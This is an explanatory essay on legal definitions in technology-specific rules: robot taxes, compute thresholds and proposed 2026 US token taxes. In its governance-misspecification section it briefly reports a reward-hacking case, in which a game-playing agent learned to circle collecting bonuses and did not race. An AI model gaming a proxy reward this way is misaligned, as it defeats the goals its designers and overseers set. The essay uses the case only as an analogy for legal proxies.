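# How laws define robots, automated decisions and frontier AI models

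## What a technology-specific rule has to define

Technology-specific rules are laws, taxes and regulations that apply to a named kind of technology, such as robots, hiring software or large AI models. Each rule depends on a legal definition to determine which firms have to pay, report, run tests or ask permission. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts hundreds of proposals for AI rules a year in the United States at the federal level alone.

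A tax on robots has to define "robot", and supermarket self-checkout tills show why that is difficult. The tills do work that cashiers used to do, which is the usual reason for wanting the tax, but they have no arms, they stay in one place, and the customer does most of the scanning. In *A Taxing Dilemma*, the tax lawyer Kovacev raises the same problem about cash machines, along with other questions a tax office would have to answer: how much autonomy a machine needs before it counts as a robot, whether software with no body counts, and whether a machine counts if it helps a worker rather than replacing one. The answers depend on what the tax is for, and whoever drafts the law has to specify them.

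A rule aimed at a harm can often avoid defining the technology. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that even experts have no decent definition of a robot, and that legislators mostly don't need one. A law can forbid dangerous driving, for example, without a court having to decide whether a car with some automatic features is a robot. Someone must still decide what counts as dangerous, but because the rule covers conduct, it doesn't have to change when the technology does. *Law Proofing the Future* goes further and opposes passing new statutes in response to new technology at all.

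That advice doesn't work in some cases. A tax has to fall on something an inspector can count. A duty to test a model before release has to apply before any harm has happened, so harm cannot be the trigger. And when a rule singles out a category of product, companies and regulators both need a way to tell what belongs in it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, says that without one, cautious companies do more than the law requires and others break it unintentionally. In tax law, a vague definition also costs the government revenue, because ambiguity should count in the taxpayer's favour, as *Taxation of Robots and AI* (Popovič and Sábo, 2022) points out.

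### Where the line can run

A rule's trigger is the condition that brings a product, model, use or company under it, and a trigger stated as a number is a threshold. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates three kinds of trigger, based on a system's design, its capabilities or its use. A definition by design might cover anything that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards. A definition by capability might cover systems that can sense their physical surroundings and move things about in them. A definition by use might cover systems that recognise faces for the police.

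Lawmakers have also drawn the line in other places. A definition by effect depends on what happens when the technology is introduced, as with a tax on robots equal to the taxes that the displaced workers used to pay. A definition by quantity of an input depends on how much of something goes into the technology. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A definition by company depends on facts about the firm, so a duty might fall on every AI developer with yearly revenue above a fixed sum, whatever models it makes.

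Schuett assesses three kinds of definition, by design, by capability and by use, against six requirements drawn from EU and American legal principles and good drafting practice. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The term "artificial intelligence" alone meets these requirements poorly. Definitions of it cover game-playing programs that need no regulation, and some only replace the vague word "intelligence" with another, "goal". All three of Schuett's kinds do better, but none meets every requirement fully. Only definitions by use avoid covering too much, and all three kinds leave out some things they should cover. Definitions by capability hold up best as technology changes.

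Popovič and Sábo, who apply the same scheme to robot taxes, are more critical of definitions based on design. They compare such a definition to a tax on everything made with flour, which would treat bread and cake alike and leave people arguing over whether rye flour counts.

Some of Schuett's ratings look generous. He rates capabilities as precise and practicable, but his examples are close to yes-or-no matters, such as whether a machine can manipulate objects. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that the capabilities of general-purpose AI models are far harder to measure than inputs, and that developers generally cannot measure them until training is over.

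Schuett's remedy is to combine elements. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built by supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added element makes the rule narrower and better targeted, but also gives a firm one more thing it can change to avoid the rule.

### Units of computation

A rule that defines a technology by its inputs needs a unit to measure them, such as the FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. AI laws usually count the total number of operations, whereas chip makers quote operations per second, which is a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need under twelve days.

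Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Legislators like it because a model's capability tends to rise with it, and developers can measure it easily and estimate it before training starts.

Inference compute is the number of operations used each time someone runs the finished model. A company trains a model once and may run it billions of times, so training compute is a poor measure of how much people use the model.

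A token is the small unit of text or other data that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Companies commonly charge for using a model by the token. A government could tax that use by the token too, much as it might tax electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

### Why definitions miss

Legal theory has terms for the ways a definition can go wrong. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even in cases it fits badly. His example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to allow only responsible drivers on the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers people who do not raise the concern behind it, such as careful fifteen-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive because it misses people who do raise that concern, such as reckless forty-year-olds. Age here is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands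 in for what lawmakers care about.

Whether a definition is under-inclusive or over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose. A robot tax that leaves out self-checkout machines is badly under-inclusive if legislators want to protect cashiers, but including the machines is over-inclusive if the concern is welders. People who vote for the same tax for different reasons will disagree about whether its definition works, and better drafting won't reconcile them.

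An official who judged every case on its merits could correct each misfit. A rule forbids this, and for Schauer that is what makes it a rule. He thinks the usual defence of rules, that they bring certainty, is often overstated, and gives more weight to how they allocate power. A police officer told to ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour decides only how fast a car was going, while one told to "ensure safe driving" decides what safe driving is. Similarly, a legislature that writes a number into an AI law takes a decision away from the regulator.

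Lawyers call the looser instruction a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes rules from standards only by whether their content is set before or after people act. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. The difference is one of degree, because a standard works almost like a list if everyone knows that the court will follow a particular government study. Rules can also draw finer distinctions than standards. Tax codes, for example, draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to decide a fair tax bill.

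Working out a rule in advance takes effort once. Under a standard, each firm and later each court has to repeat the work, so rules tend to suit conduct that recurs in much the same form. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule they can look up than a standard that gets its content only after they act. But when a technology changes every few months, a rule worked out in advance goes out of date. Casey and Lemley therefore favour deciding case by case what is a robot, with courts in the lead. Where a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and keep it short-lived. Schuett answers that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He grants that his preference for definitions in statutes partly reflects his training in a civil law country.

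Courts are also better placed to correct a definition that covers too much than one that covers too little. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Making an exception for a guide dog seems a more modest use of authority than extending the rule to a bear, which the sign doesn't mention. If judges share that intuition, they may narrow a definition that is too broad, but the legislature will usually have to widen one that is too narrow.

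The Audio Home Recording Act, an American statute of 1992, went wrong in the second way and is a case study in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI. Congress allowed people to copy music at home, and in exchange added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. The drafters expected digital audio tape to dominate home recording. They defined the equipment by its ability to copy "digital musical recordings", and they excluded from that phrase recordings on any object "in which one or more computer programs are fixed", which in practice meant hard drives. Digital tape never became popular. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its files from a computer's hard drive, the court held that the Act did not cover the player, though it acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

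The paper calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, in which a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve its purpose. The term comes from AI safety research, where designers often cannot state exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. In a well-known case, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The program learned to score more by circling to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats as it went.

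A rule can fit its purpose imperfectly without being misspecified. A speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is still a better rule than "drive safely" because people can follow it and police can enforce it. Calling a rule misspecified therefore requires judging how much misfit is too much, and it assumes a purpose to measure against, which legislators do not always share. The concept is most useful for failures like the Act's, where the proxy no longer corresponds to any purpose its drafters could have had.

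A rule is more likely to miss the risk it targets when it relies on a chain of proxies. A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and capability as a proxy for risk, so it can fail if either proxy is poor. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it.

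### What happens at a threshold

A numerical threshold gives companies an incentive to stay just below it. Suppose a law imposes a flat duty of $300,000 a year on any retailer with 100 or more self-checkout tills, and each till adds $20,000 to yearly profit.

| Tills | Profit before duty | Duty | Profit after duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $1,980,000 | $0 | $1,980,000 |
| 100 | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
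| 107 | $2,140,000 | $300,000 | $1,840,000 |
| 113 | $2,260,000 | $300,000 | $1,960,000 |
| 114 | $2,280,000 | $300,000 | $1,980,000 |
| 120 | $2,400,000 | $300,000 | $2,100,000 |

A retailer with 100 or more tills owes a duty of $280,000 a year. Cutting back to 99 tills is more profitable if the tills above 99 earn less than the duty, which is the case for retailers with 100 to 113 tills. At 114 the two options are equally profitable, and above that it is more profitable to keep the tills and pay. If the duty doubled, cutting back would be more profitable for retailers with up to 128 tills.

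Economists call such a jump a notch. If retailers respond as the arithmetic suggests, they will bunch at 99 tills and few will have between 100 and 113, though the cost of removing tills would blur the pattern. A duty of $3,000 on each till from the hundredth onward would not cause this bunching, because every extra till would still add $17,000. Taxes can fairly easily be made to rise gradually like this, but other obligations often can't. Writing a safety report, for example, costs roughly the same for a firm just over the threshold as for one far above it.

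Besides shrinking, a firm can also escape a rule through reclassification, which changes a label or description but not the thing itself. Suppose the law covers any till that a customer can use without help from staff, and a retailer has 105. It could split its shops between two companies on paper, or start calling ten of the tills "assisted" while they work exactly as before. Kaplow similarly notes that when firms report on themselves, more detailed rules lead some of them to study the law only to learn how best to report what they already do. An inspector who checks what firms actually do, and not just their paperwork, can catch much of this.

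Redesign is harder to stop. The retailer could reprogram the tills so that a clerk must press a button once per sale. The machines would then fall outside the definition without the firm having lied about them. The court in the Rio case recognized that any recording device could escape the Act in a similar way if its maker routed the music through a computer first. The usual response is to rewrite the definition, but firms can then redesign their products again.

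The retailer could instead take out some tills and hire cashiers, which is a real change of behaviour. Whether a response counts as redesign or real change depends on what the law is for. The button does keep a clerk in the shop, perhaps one for a dozen tills. A retailer that scraps six tills to get down to 99 has changed what it does, but may not have hired anyone.

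## Robot taxes and the problem of saying what a robot is

Most proposals for a robot tax start from the fact that governments tax work more heavily than machines. Kovacev notes that taxes on personal income and payrolls brought in 64.2 percent of all tax revenue in the United States in 2015. A company that replaces a cashier with a machine no longer pays payroll tax on the cashier's wage, and it can deduct the price of the machine from its taxable profit, sometimes all in the first year. Some supporters want a robot tax to make up the lost revenue, while others want it to slow job losses or pay for retraining.

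### The European Parliament's list of features

In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots. It asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for a common definition of "smart autonomous robots" and listed features to base it on. Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, and it analyses those data. It has a "physical support", roughly a body, and adapts its behaviour to its surroundings. The ability to learn by itself was optional.

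Later writers often take the list from Nevejans (2016), *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study that the Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned to assess the draft. Nevejans, a French legal scholar, welcomed a common definition but said this one excluded many robots. Humans steer most surgical robots and drones remotely, so these machines aren't autonomous. The Parliament kept a clause that defined autonomy as deciding "independently of external control or influence", although Nevejans had objected that a robot with sensors constantly responds to outside influence.

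Delvaux's main concern was liability, or who should pay when a robot injures someone and nobody can trace the fault to a person. Autonomy and adaptation matter for liability because they make a machine's behaviour hard to foresee, but they have much less to do with whether the machine took someone's job. A factory arm that has no sensors and repeats one programmed weld all day doesn't meet the listed criteria, though it may well do work that a welder used to do.

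The committee's final version, in January 2017, also suggested examining a tax on the work robots do, or a fee for using them, to support and retrain people who had lost their jobs. The full European Parliament dropped the idea from the resolution it adopted on 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution's list of robot features requires only "a minor physical support". It also adds a new condition, "absence of life in the biological sense", which excludes animals such as sheepdogs that would meet the other conditions.

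### Gates's proposal and the Korean tax credit

The next day the news site Quartz published an interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued for taxing robots. He reasoned that a factory worker who earns $50,000 pays income tax and social security contributions, so a robot that does the same work should be taxed at a similar level. He did not define a robot or propose a method for taxing one. *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?* (Bogenschneider, 2020) quotes him describing "Exactly how you'd do it, measure it" as something for people to start talking about.

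That August, the South Korean government was planning to reduce a tax credit, which journalists reported as a plan for the world's first robot tax. The description has stuck, but Kovacev goes through the Korean rules and shows that it is wrong. Companies could already subtract from their tax bill 3 percent of what they spent on "productivity increase facilities", or 7 percent if they were small or medium-sized. Early in 2018, the National Assembly cut this credit by two percentage points. A large company that bought equipment for 100 million won then saved 1 million won in tax instead of 3 million, so it still paid less tax than if it had bought nothing.

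The credit depended on a list of equipment, not on a definition of a robot. The statute left "productivity increase facilities" to be defined by presidential decree, and the decree left the definition to a ministry, whose list included computer-aided design systems, process controls and machinery for loading goods in warehouses. Korea did have a legal definition of an "intelligent robot", in a law to promote the robot industry that Nevejans quotes, but the tax officials used their own list.

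Such a list works better for a subsidy than for a tax. Companies want a subsidy to cover their equipment, so they will tell officials about new machines. Kovacev points out that with a tax, nobody has a reason to report new machines, so the tax office has to keep up with the technology by itself.

Korean companies installed fewer new industrial robots in 2017 than the year before, the first fall since 2012. Kovacev mentions this as possible evidence that the cut to the tax credit slowed automation, though he leaves the cause open. The evidence is weak because the smaller credit applied only from 2018, so companies that wanted the full credit had a reason to buy in 2017. The cut was also only about 2 percent of a machine's price. In July 2019 the government announced plans to raise the credit again because economic growth had slowed.

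### The case that no definition works

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's idea "profoundly misguided". One of his objections was that he saw no logic in taxing robots alone when airport check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labour. A legislature could instead tax all labour-saving equipment, but that would be close to a general tax on investment, and economists disagree about whether to tax capital or consumption.

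Kovacev, a lawyer who handles tax disputes, objects that engineers' definitions of a robot tend to rest on autonomy and decision-making, which judges and tax inspectors are poorly equipped to assess. He expects companies to exploit any vagueness. One of his examples is a Maryland case from 1987. The state taxed the receipts of places that served refreshments and put on a "performance", and its tax office billed the owner of three Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, where a mechanical mouse and other mechanical characters sang to children. A state appeals court ruled that a pre-programmed robot has no skill, so it can no more perform music than a jukebox can. Kovacev asks whether the answer would change if the mouse composed its own songs.

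The case might support his argument, but it also counts a little against it. The court settled the dispute without defining a robot, because the tax was on performances. Judges can often decide whether a particular machine fits an ordinary word. It is harder to write a definition in advance that thousands of companies can apply to their own equipment, and few legislatures have tried.

### What legislatures wrote

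In 2017 Oreste Pastorelli, a Socialist member of the Italian parliament, introduced what Kovacev calls the first European robot tax bill. It would have raised a company's corporate tax rate by 1 percent if its production was "implemented and managed predominantly from artificial intelligence systems and robotics". Pastorelli didn't define "artificial intelligence systems" or "robotics", or say whether "predominantly" referred to hours, output or cost. A car plant where robots did most of the welding might therefore have avoided the higher rate if an inspector went by wages instead.

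A company could avoid the increase by spending 0.5 percent of its revenue on retraining, but for almost every company that would have cost more than the increase itself. If a company's profits are a tenth of its revenue, an extra percentage point of tax costs it 0.1 percent of revenue, a fifth of the cost of the retraining. The bill never got out of committee.

Members of Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed a more specific bill, also in 2017. It would have charged shops 10,000 Swiss francs a month for each automated cashier, defined as a device on which customers can pay "without the intervention of store personnel". Most of the money would have gone to shops that had no such machines. Kovacev considers the definition reasonably precise because it names a single kind of device. Shops could still have avoided the charge easily by adding a button for a clerk to press, or by letting customers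 scan and pay on their own phones, which shops don't install. This bill also stalled in committee.

American lawmakers have concentrated on self-driving vehicles. In 2017, Nevada enacted a 3 percent tax on fares for rides in a "fully autonomous vehicle". The statute defines this as one whose driving system is designed to work at Level 4 or 5 of J3016, a scale from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions, while a Level 4 car does so only within set limits, such as one city. A Massachusetts bill proposing a tax of at least 2.5 cents a mile used the same scale.

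Drafters in San Francisco and Tennessee used ordinary language, describing technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control" of a human operator. Kovacev warns that cruise control might meet that description. San Francisco's text also covered any vehicle that had the technology, even when a person was driving. Tennessee's definition was narrower than he suggests, because it also required the system to work without a human monitoring it, and a driver using cruise control still has to watch the road. Tennessee legislators dropped the tax before passing the rest of the bill.

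Kovacev also doubts the technical definition, because a judge might have to choose between rival experts. Nevada's version still looks the hardest to avoid. A robotaxi company saves money by having no driver, and it can't plausibly claim that a car with nobody at the wheel merely has driver assistance. To escape the tax it would have to bring the driver back, which would serve the tax's purpose if that purpose is to protect drivers. It could instead have someone drive the car from an office, but San Francisco's drafters anticipated this and covered vehicles that a remote driver can control.

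Kovacev reaches a similar conclusion, though he would rather have no robot tax. If politicians insist on one, he wants it to cover a narrow type of machine, such as a robot barista, and to refer to a technical standard where one exists. He would also apply it where customers can't easily go elsewhere. He concedes that a tax like this protects only baristas, and that well-connected trades would lobby for similar protection.

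### Taxes that leave robots out of the wording

Bogenschneider, an American tax scholar, thinks the critics exaggerate the difficulty of defining a robot. He argues that owners already have to classify their machines for tax. A dishwasher used in a business, for example, is treated differently from one used at home, and the tax office can check during an audit. The comparison only partly works, because the owner of a dishwasher has to report what it is used for, which the owner usually knows. A robot tax would require owners to judge what kind of machine they have, and their tax would depend on the answer.

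Bogenschneider and the law professor Ryan Abbott have also proposed several tax changes, some of which need no definition of a robot. A government could make people cheaper to employ by abolishing employers' payroll taxes, or it could raise the general corporate tax rate. It could also charge what they call a corporate self-employment tax on companies that make large profits with few staff, based on the ratio of profits to total pay.

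A tax office can find both of those figures in a company's accounts, but the ratio is a loose proxy for automation. A patent-licensing firm with $10 million in profit and $1 million in pay has a ratio of ten, though it may use almost no automation. A fully automated warehouse that breaks even has a ratio of zero. The government could compare each company with the norm for its industry, which would help the patent firm. But if a whole industry automated together, its norm would change too.

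Bogenschneider rates eleven robot tax designs for how easily companies could avoid them, and stresses that the ratings are preliminary. He rates the corporate self-employment tax as hard to avoid and a higher corporate tax rate as easy to avoid. The difference is hard to accept because both taxes depend on reported profits, and he describes how multinational companies move profits between countries. A company could also lower its ratio of profits to payroll without changing its use of machines, by buying a cleaning business with a large payroll and small profits.

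Two of the other designs would still require a definition. One would deny tax deductions for automated equipment, so officials would have to decide which equipment is automated. The other would charge employers for layoffs caused by automation, so officials would have to determine whether automation caused a layoff.

Kovacev prefers to tie tax breaks to wages, which also avoids having to define "robot". The United States used to have a deduction for domestic production that could not exceed half of a company's wage bill. But companies might hire people they don't need just to qualify for the tax break. Something similar happened at newspapers after typesetting machines arrived. A printers' union got publishers to pay compositors to hand-set advertisements that a machine had already set, a practice known as "setting bogus".

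### Sorting robots by use and autonomy

Popovič and Sábo would keep the word "robot" and divide robots into numbered classes, much as a customs tariff does with goods. A robot's class would depend on its use, such as mining, farming or medicine, and on how much it needs a human operator. Some robots need an operator all the time. Some need one only to set up each new job, like a computer-controlled milling machine that cuts whatever design someone enters. Others need no operator. Popovič and Sábo suggest higher taxes for robots with more autonomy.

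An inspector could check most of this, but companies could change how they operate to alter a robot's autonomy class. A company could assign one employee to watch forty robots and argue that each has an operator, unless the law specifies how much attention an operator must give. General-purpose robots are even harder to check, because their tax would depend on what they actually do. Popovič and Sábo suggest that the robot might record this itself, but the tax would then rely on records from a machine the taxpayer owns.

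Popovič and Sábo would have manufacturers classify their own robots, since manufacturers know what they built, and would make them liable for the tax if they get it wrong. This requires a definition of a robot manufacturer, and for that Popovič and Sábo reuse the feature list from the Parliament's study. They deny that this is circular, because one definition decides who must register and the other sorts the robots. They are right, but the two definitions don't cover the same machines. An ordinary milling machine follows its instructions and doesn't adapt to its surroundings. A company that made only such machines would probably not have to register, even though Popovič and Sábo use them as an example of the middle class of robots.

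### Taxing the lost job

Other proposals base the tax on the jobs lost to automation. Ameya Pawar, a political candidate in Chicago, wanted companies that replaced employees with automation to pay the displaced workers' annual salaries as a tax. A more common version charges only the taxes those workers used to pay. Either way, the tax office must find out how many people lost their jobs because of a machine, and layoff records can show how many were dismissed but not why. Kovacev asks what should happen if a company buys a robot and dismisses nobody, or dismisses unskilled workers and hires technicians to work with the robot.

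Companies could avoid such a tax in several ways. A company could wait for workers to leave and not replace them, or lay them off in a bad year and buy the machines later. It could also hurry to lay them off before the law took effect, so legislators would have to measure staff numbers from an earlier date.

The biggest gap is that the tax misses companies that never hire the workers. Suppose an old warehouse replaces 40 of its 100 workers, each paid $40,000, with machines. American payroll taxes are 15.3 percent of wages, or $6,120 per worker, so a tax equal to the lost payroll tax would cost the warehouse $244,800 a year. A competitor that opens next door with the same machines and 60 workers owes nothing, because it displaced nobody. The old company could close its warehouse and pay the new one to handle its goods.

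Xavier Oberson, a Swiss tax scholar, would close this gap by taxing an imputed salary, which is what people would have earned for doing the robot's work. The new warehouse would then owe tax too. But no one receives that salary, so someone has to estimate it. Switzerland already taxes homeowners on the rent they would pay if they didn't own their homes. According to Kovacev, owners understate the rent and claim large deductions for mortgages and expenses, and the tax loses money overall.

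In 2026 Gates suggested taxing a "unit of labour", whether a person or a machine performs it. Such a tax needs no definition of a robot and no evidence of layoffs, and it treats old and new companies alike, but it does require choosing a unit. Hours are a workable unit for people, but an hour of a machine's time might replace ten people or none. Tasks are easier to count where the work is uniform, such as sorting parcels, though companies could then combine several tasks into one. The American bills of 2026 on AI tokens and AI companies would tax things that are easier to count.

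### One warehouse under four tests

A wholesale warehouse with a sales counter shows how much the definitions differ. It has mobile robots that carry shelves and steer around people, a conveyor belt that runs at a fixed speed, handheld scanners, online scheduling software and self-checkout tills. It also has a robot arm that stacks boxes by repeating one programmed movement.

The first test is the feature list from the Parliament's study. The second comes from ISO 8373, an international standard for robotics vocabulary. In the 2012 definition that Nevejans quotes, a "smart robot" is a robot that works by sensing its surroundings, interacting with outside sources, or both, and that adjusts what it does accordingly. To meet this definition, a machine must first be a robot, which the standard defines elsewhere as, roughly, a programmable mechanism that moves or handles things with some autonomy.

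The third test uses the Harmonized System, the product list that customs offices around the world share. Since 2022 it has had one subheading for industrial robots that lift and handle goods and another for other industrial robots. Under the fourth test, the warehouse pays $6,120 a year for each worker it laid off because of the equipment. In this example it laid off ten people because of the mobile robots, two because of the arm, two because of the software and three because of the tills. The conveyor was there from the start, so it caused no layoffs. The scanners caused none either, but they allowed the company to leave five vacancies unfilled.

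| Equipment | Parliament study's features | ISO 8373 "smart robot" | Customs: industrial robots | Displaced payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots | Taxed | Taxed | Doubtful; may count as works trucks | $61,200 |
| Robot arm | Not taxed; doesn't adapt | Not taxed; doesn't adapt | Taxed | $12,240 |
| Conveyor | Not taxed | Not taxed | Not taxed; has its own heading | $0 |
| Scanners | Not taxed | Not taxed | Not taxed | $0, or $30,600 if vacancies count |
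| Scheduling software | Doubtful; depends on "physical support" | Not taxed | Not taxed | $12,240 |
| Self-checkout tills | Doubtful; depends on "adapts" | Not taxed | Not taxed | $18,360 |

The arm is the machine most people would call a robot, but both definitions based on adaptation exclude it. If the company added a camera so that the arm could find crooked boxes, the arm would become taxable under both, though it might replace no more workers than before. The software could have the features the Parliament listed if the server it runs on counts as its physical support. This is easier to argue because the 2017 resolution requires only minor physical support.

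The customs test is the easiest to apply at a border, where officers already classify goods. But it covers little of what the warehouse uses, and whether it covers the mobile robots may depend on whether an officer classifies them as robots or as small trucks. Only the displaced-payroll test clearly covers the software and the tills. A tax based on that test would raise $104,040 a year from this warehouse, or $134,640 if the unfilled vacancies counted.

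An identical warehouse that opened this year would get the same results under the first three tests but owe nothing under the fourth. A tax based on an imputed salary or on units of labour would cover it, but an assessor would have to estimate how many people would be needed to do the equipment's work, with no former staff to count. The older warehouse might offer a guide for the mobile robots, but not for the conveyor belt, because neither warehouse ever ran without one. The assessor would have to estimate how many porters would be needed in its place.

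## Taxes on AI tokens, data centres and AI companies

In 2026 American politicians began proposing taxes on things that companies already measure. AI companies count tokens to bill customers, data centres have electricity meters, and every company keeps records of its revenue and shareholders. Ten of the 34 possible taxes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) fall on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, and only four on employers that automate.

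Tokens can be hard to define for tax purposes, even though their use is metered. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, made the same objection to taxing robots and tokens in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). "What counts as one robot?" he asked. He thought one token was just as hard to identify, because digital things can be divided and rearranged in endless ways.

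The objection is weaker for tokens than for robots. Within one model, a token has an exact meaning because a program called a tokenizer splits the text by fixed rules and the company bills for the resulting tokens. But Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the number also depends on the language. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by taxing the sale price of tokens instead of their number.

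### H.R. 10044: tokens or revenue, whichever is higher

Representative Greg Casar of Texas took this approach in H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which he introduced on 6 August 2026. The bill would create an excise tax (a tax on a particular product or activity) to fund public jobs in fields such as child care and housing construction. It covers anyone who develops a foundation model (a large model that companies can adapt to many tasks) or sells access to one. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill also covers companies that modify such models and excludes some research and non-profit uses.

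Each company owes the higher of a token-based amount and a transaction-based amount. The token-based amount is 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens the company processes. The transaction-based amount is 3 percent of what it charges for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. These rates apply while unemployment is at 5 percent or less and rise when unemployment is higher.

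Casar explained the two amounts in a New York Times interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. He said that AI companies now use tokens as their unit, and that taxing the higher amount would prevent them from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token".

At the starting rates, the "token tax" would be a 3 percent tax on revenue for most companies that sell AI to paying customers. If a company sells all its tokens at the market price, their value equals its revenue, so the revenue amount (3 percent) is higher than the token amount (2 percent). The token amount is higher only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also suggested a 3 percent tax.

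The token amount matters when a company offers its AI for free. Suppose a chatbot maker earns $400 million from subscribers, but the tokens it processes for all users, paying or not, would sell for $900 million. Its revenue amount is $12 million and its token amount $18 million, so it owes $18 million. Without the token amount, the company could offer the chatbot for free, earn its money from advertising and owe little.

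A company could also hide its AI revenue in a bundle. Suppose an office software package with an AI assistant costs $30 a month, and the seller attributes only $2 of that to the assistant. The revenue amount is 6 cents. If the assistant processes tokens worth $6, the token amount is 12 cents, so the seller gains less by attributing so little revenue to the assistant. The seller could still dispute the $6, since nobody bought those tokens separately. Token prices differ greatly between models, and the seller would compare its assistant with the cheapest model it could find.

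The tax is too broad if its purpose is to make companies pay for lost jobs, because it covers a tool that helps nurses write up their notes as well as one that replaces clerks. It may also tax some services twice. If a developer sells access for $100 to a company that resells it for $150, and each owes 3 percent on its own sales, the government collects $7.50, compared with $4.50 if the developer sold directly to the final customer for $150. Unless the Treasury gave resellers credit for tax already paid, the tax would favour developers that sell directly to final customers.

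Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different rule because there may be no sale to tax. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. As with taxes on displaced workers, the tax office would have to find out why a company employs fewer people. A company could say it installed the model to answer customers faster, and then leave vacancies unfilled. Companies would also have a reason to switch to downloaded models, because the tax applies to paid models whatever the customer does with them.

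The tax rate on AI follows U-4, an official unemployment measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work. Casar describes the rate as rising if AI causes job losses, but U-4 doesn't separate the causes of unemployment, so an ordinary recession would raise the rate too.

### What happens when a company changes its tokenizer

Some proposals would charge a fixed sum for each token. As a candidate for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that large AI companies process. The businessman Mark Cuban suggested charging less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*.

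Suppose a company processes a trillion tokens a month and charges $5 per million. A flat tax of 10 cents per million tokens and a 2 percent tax on token value would each cost it $100,000 a month. The company then introduces a tokenizer that splits the same text into 30 percent fewer tokens. It can raise its price per token so that customers pay the same for the same text, or leave the price unchanged and let their bills fall.

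| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer, same bill for same text | New tokenizer, same price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 700 billion | 700 billion |
| Price per million | $5.00 | $7.14 | $5.00 |
| Revenue | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Flat charge, 10 cents per million | $100,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 2% of token value | $100,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| H.R. 10044 (3% of revenue is higher) | $150,000 | $150,000 | $105,000 |

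Under a flat charge, the company can save $30,000 a month in tax while its customers receive the same text at the same price. Under a charge on value, it can save tax only by giving up $1.5 million in revenue. A tax inspector couldn't easily treat the new tokenizer as avoidance, because companies also have good engineering reasons to use fewer tokens. Irwin and colleagues welcome the incentive, since shorter token sequences take less energy to process.

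A flat charge per token also falls most heavily on cheap models. Ten cents per million tokens is 2 percent of a $5 price but half of a 20-cent price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this, but people whose language takes more tokens to write already pay more for the same sentence, and they would pay proportionally more tax.

Irwin and colleagues use a similar example to argue that tokens are a better tax base than floating-point operations (FLOPs). If a developer makes its model twice as efficient, so that 1,000 tokens take half as many operations, a tax on operations falls by half even though the tokens replace just as much human work. This objection is fair, but a flat charge per token has the same weakness, because a new tokenizer can change the number of tokens used for the same work. The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it is a percentage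 of the billed cost.

### S. 4825: half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require some companies to pay a tax in shares. A taxed company would have to issue new shares until the government owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million. A public investment fund would hold the shares and use its votes to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety. Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care.

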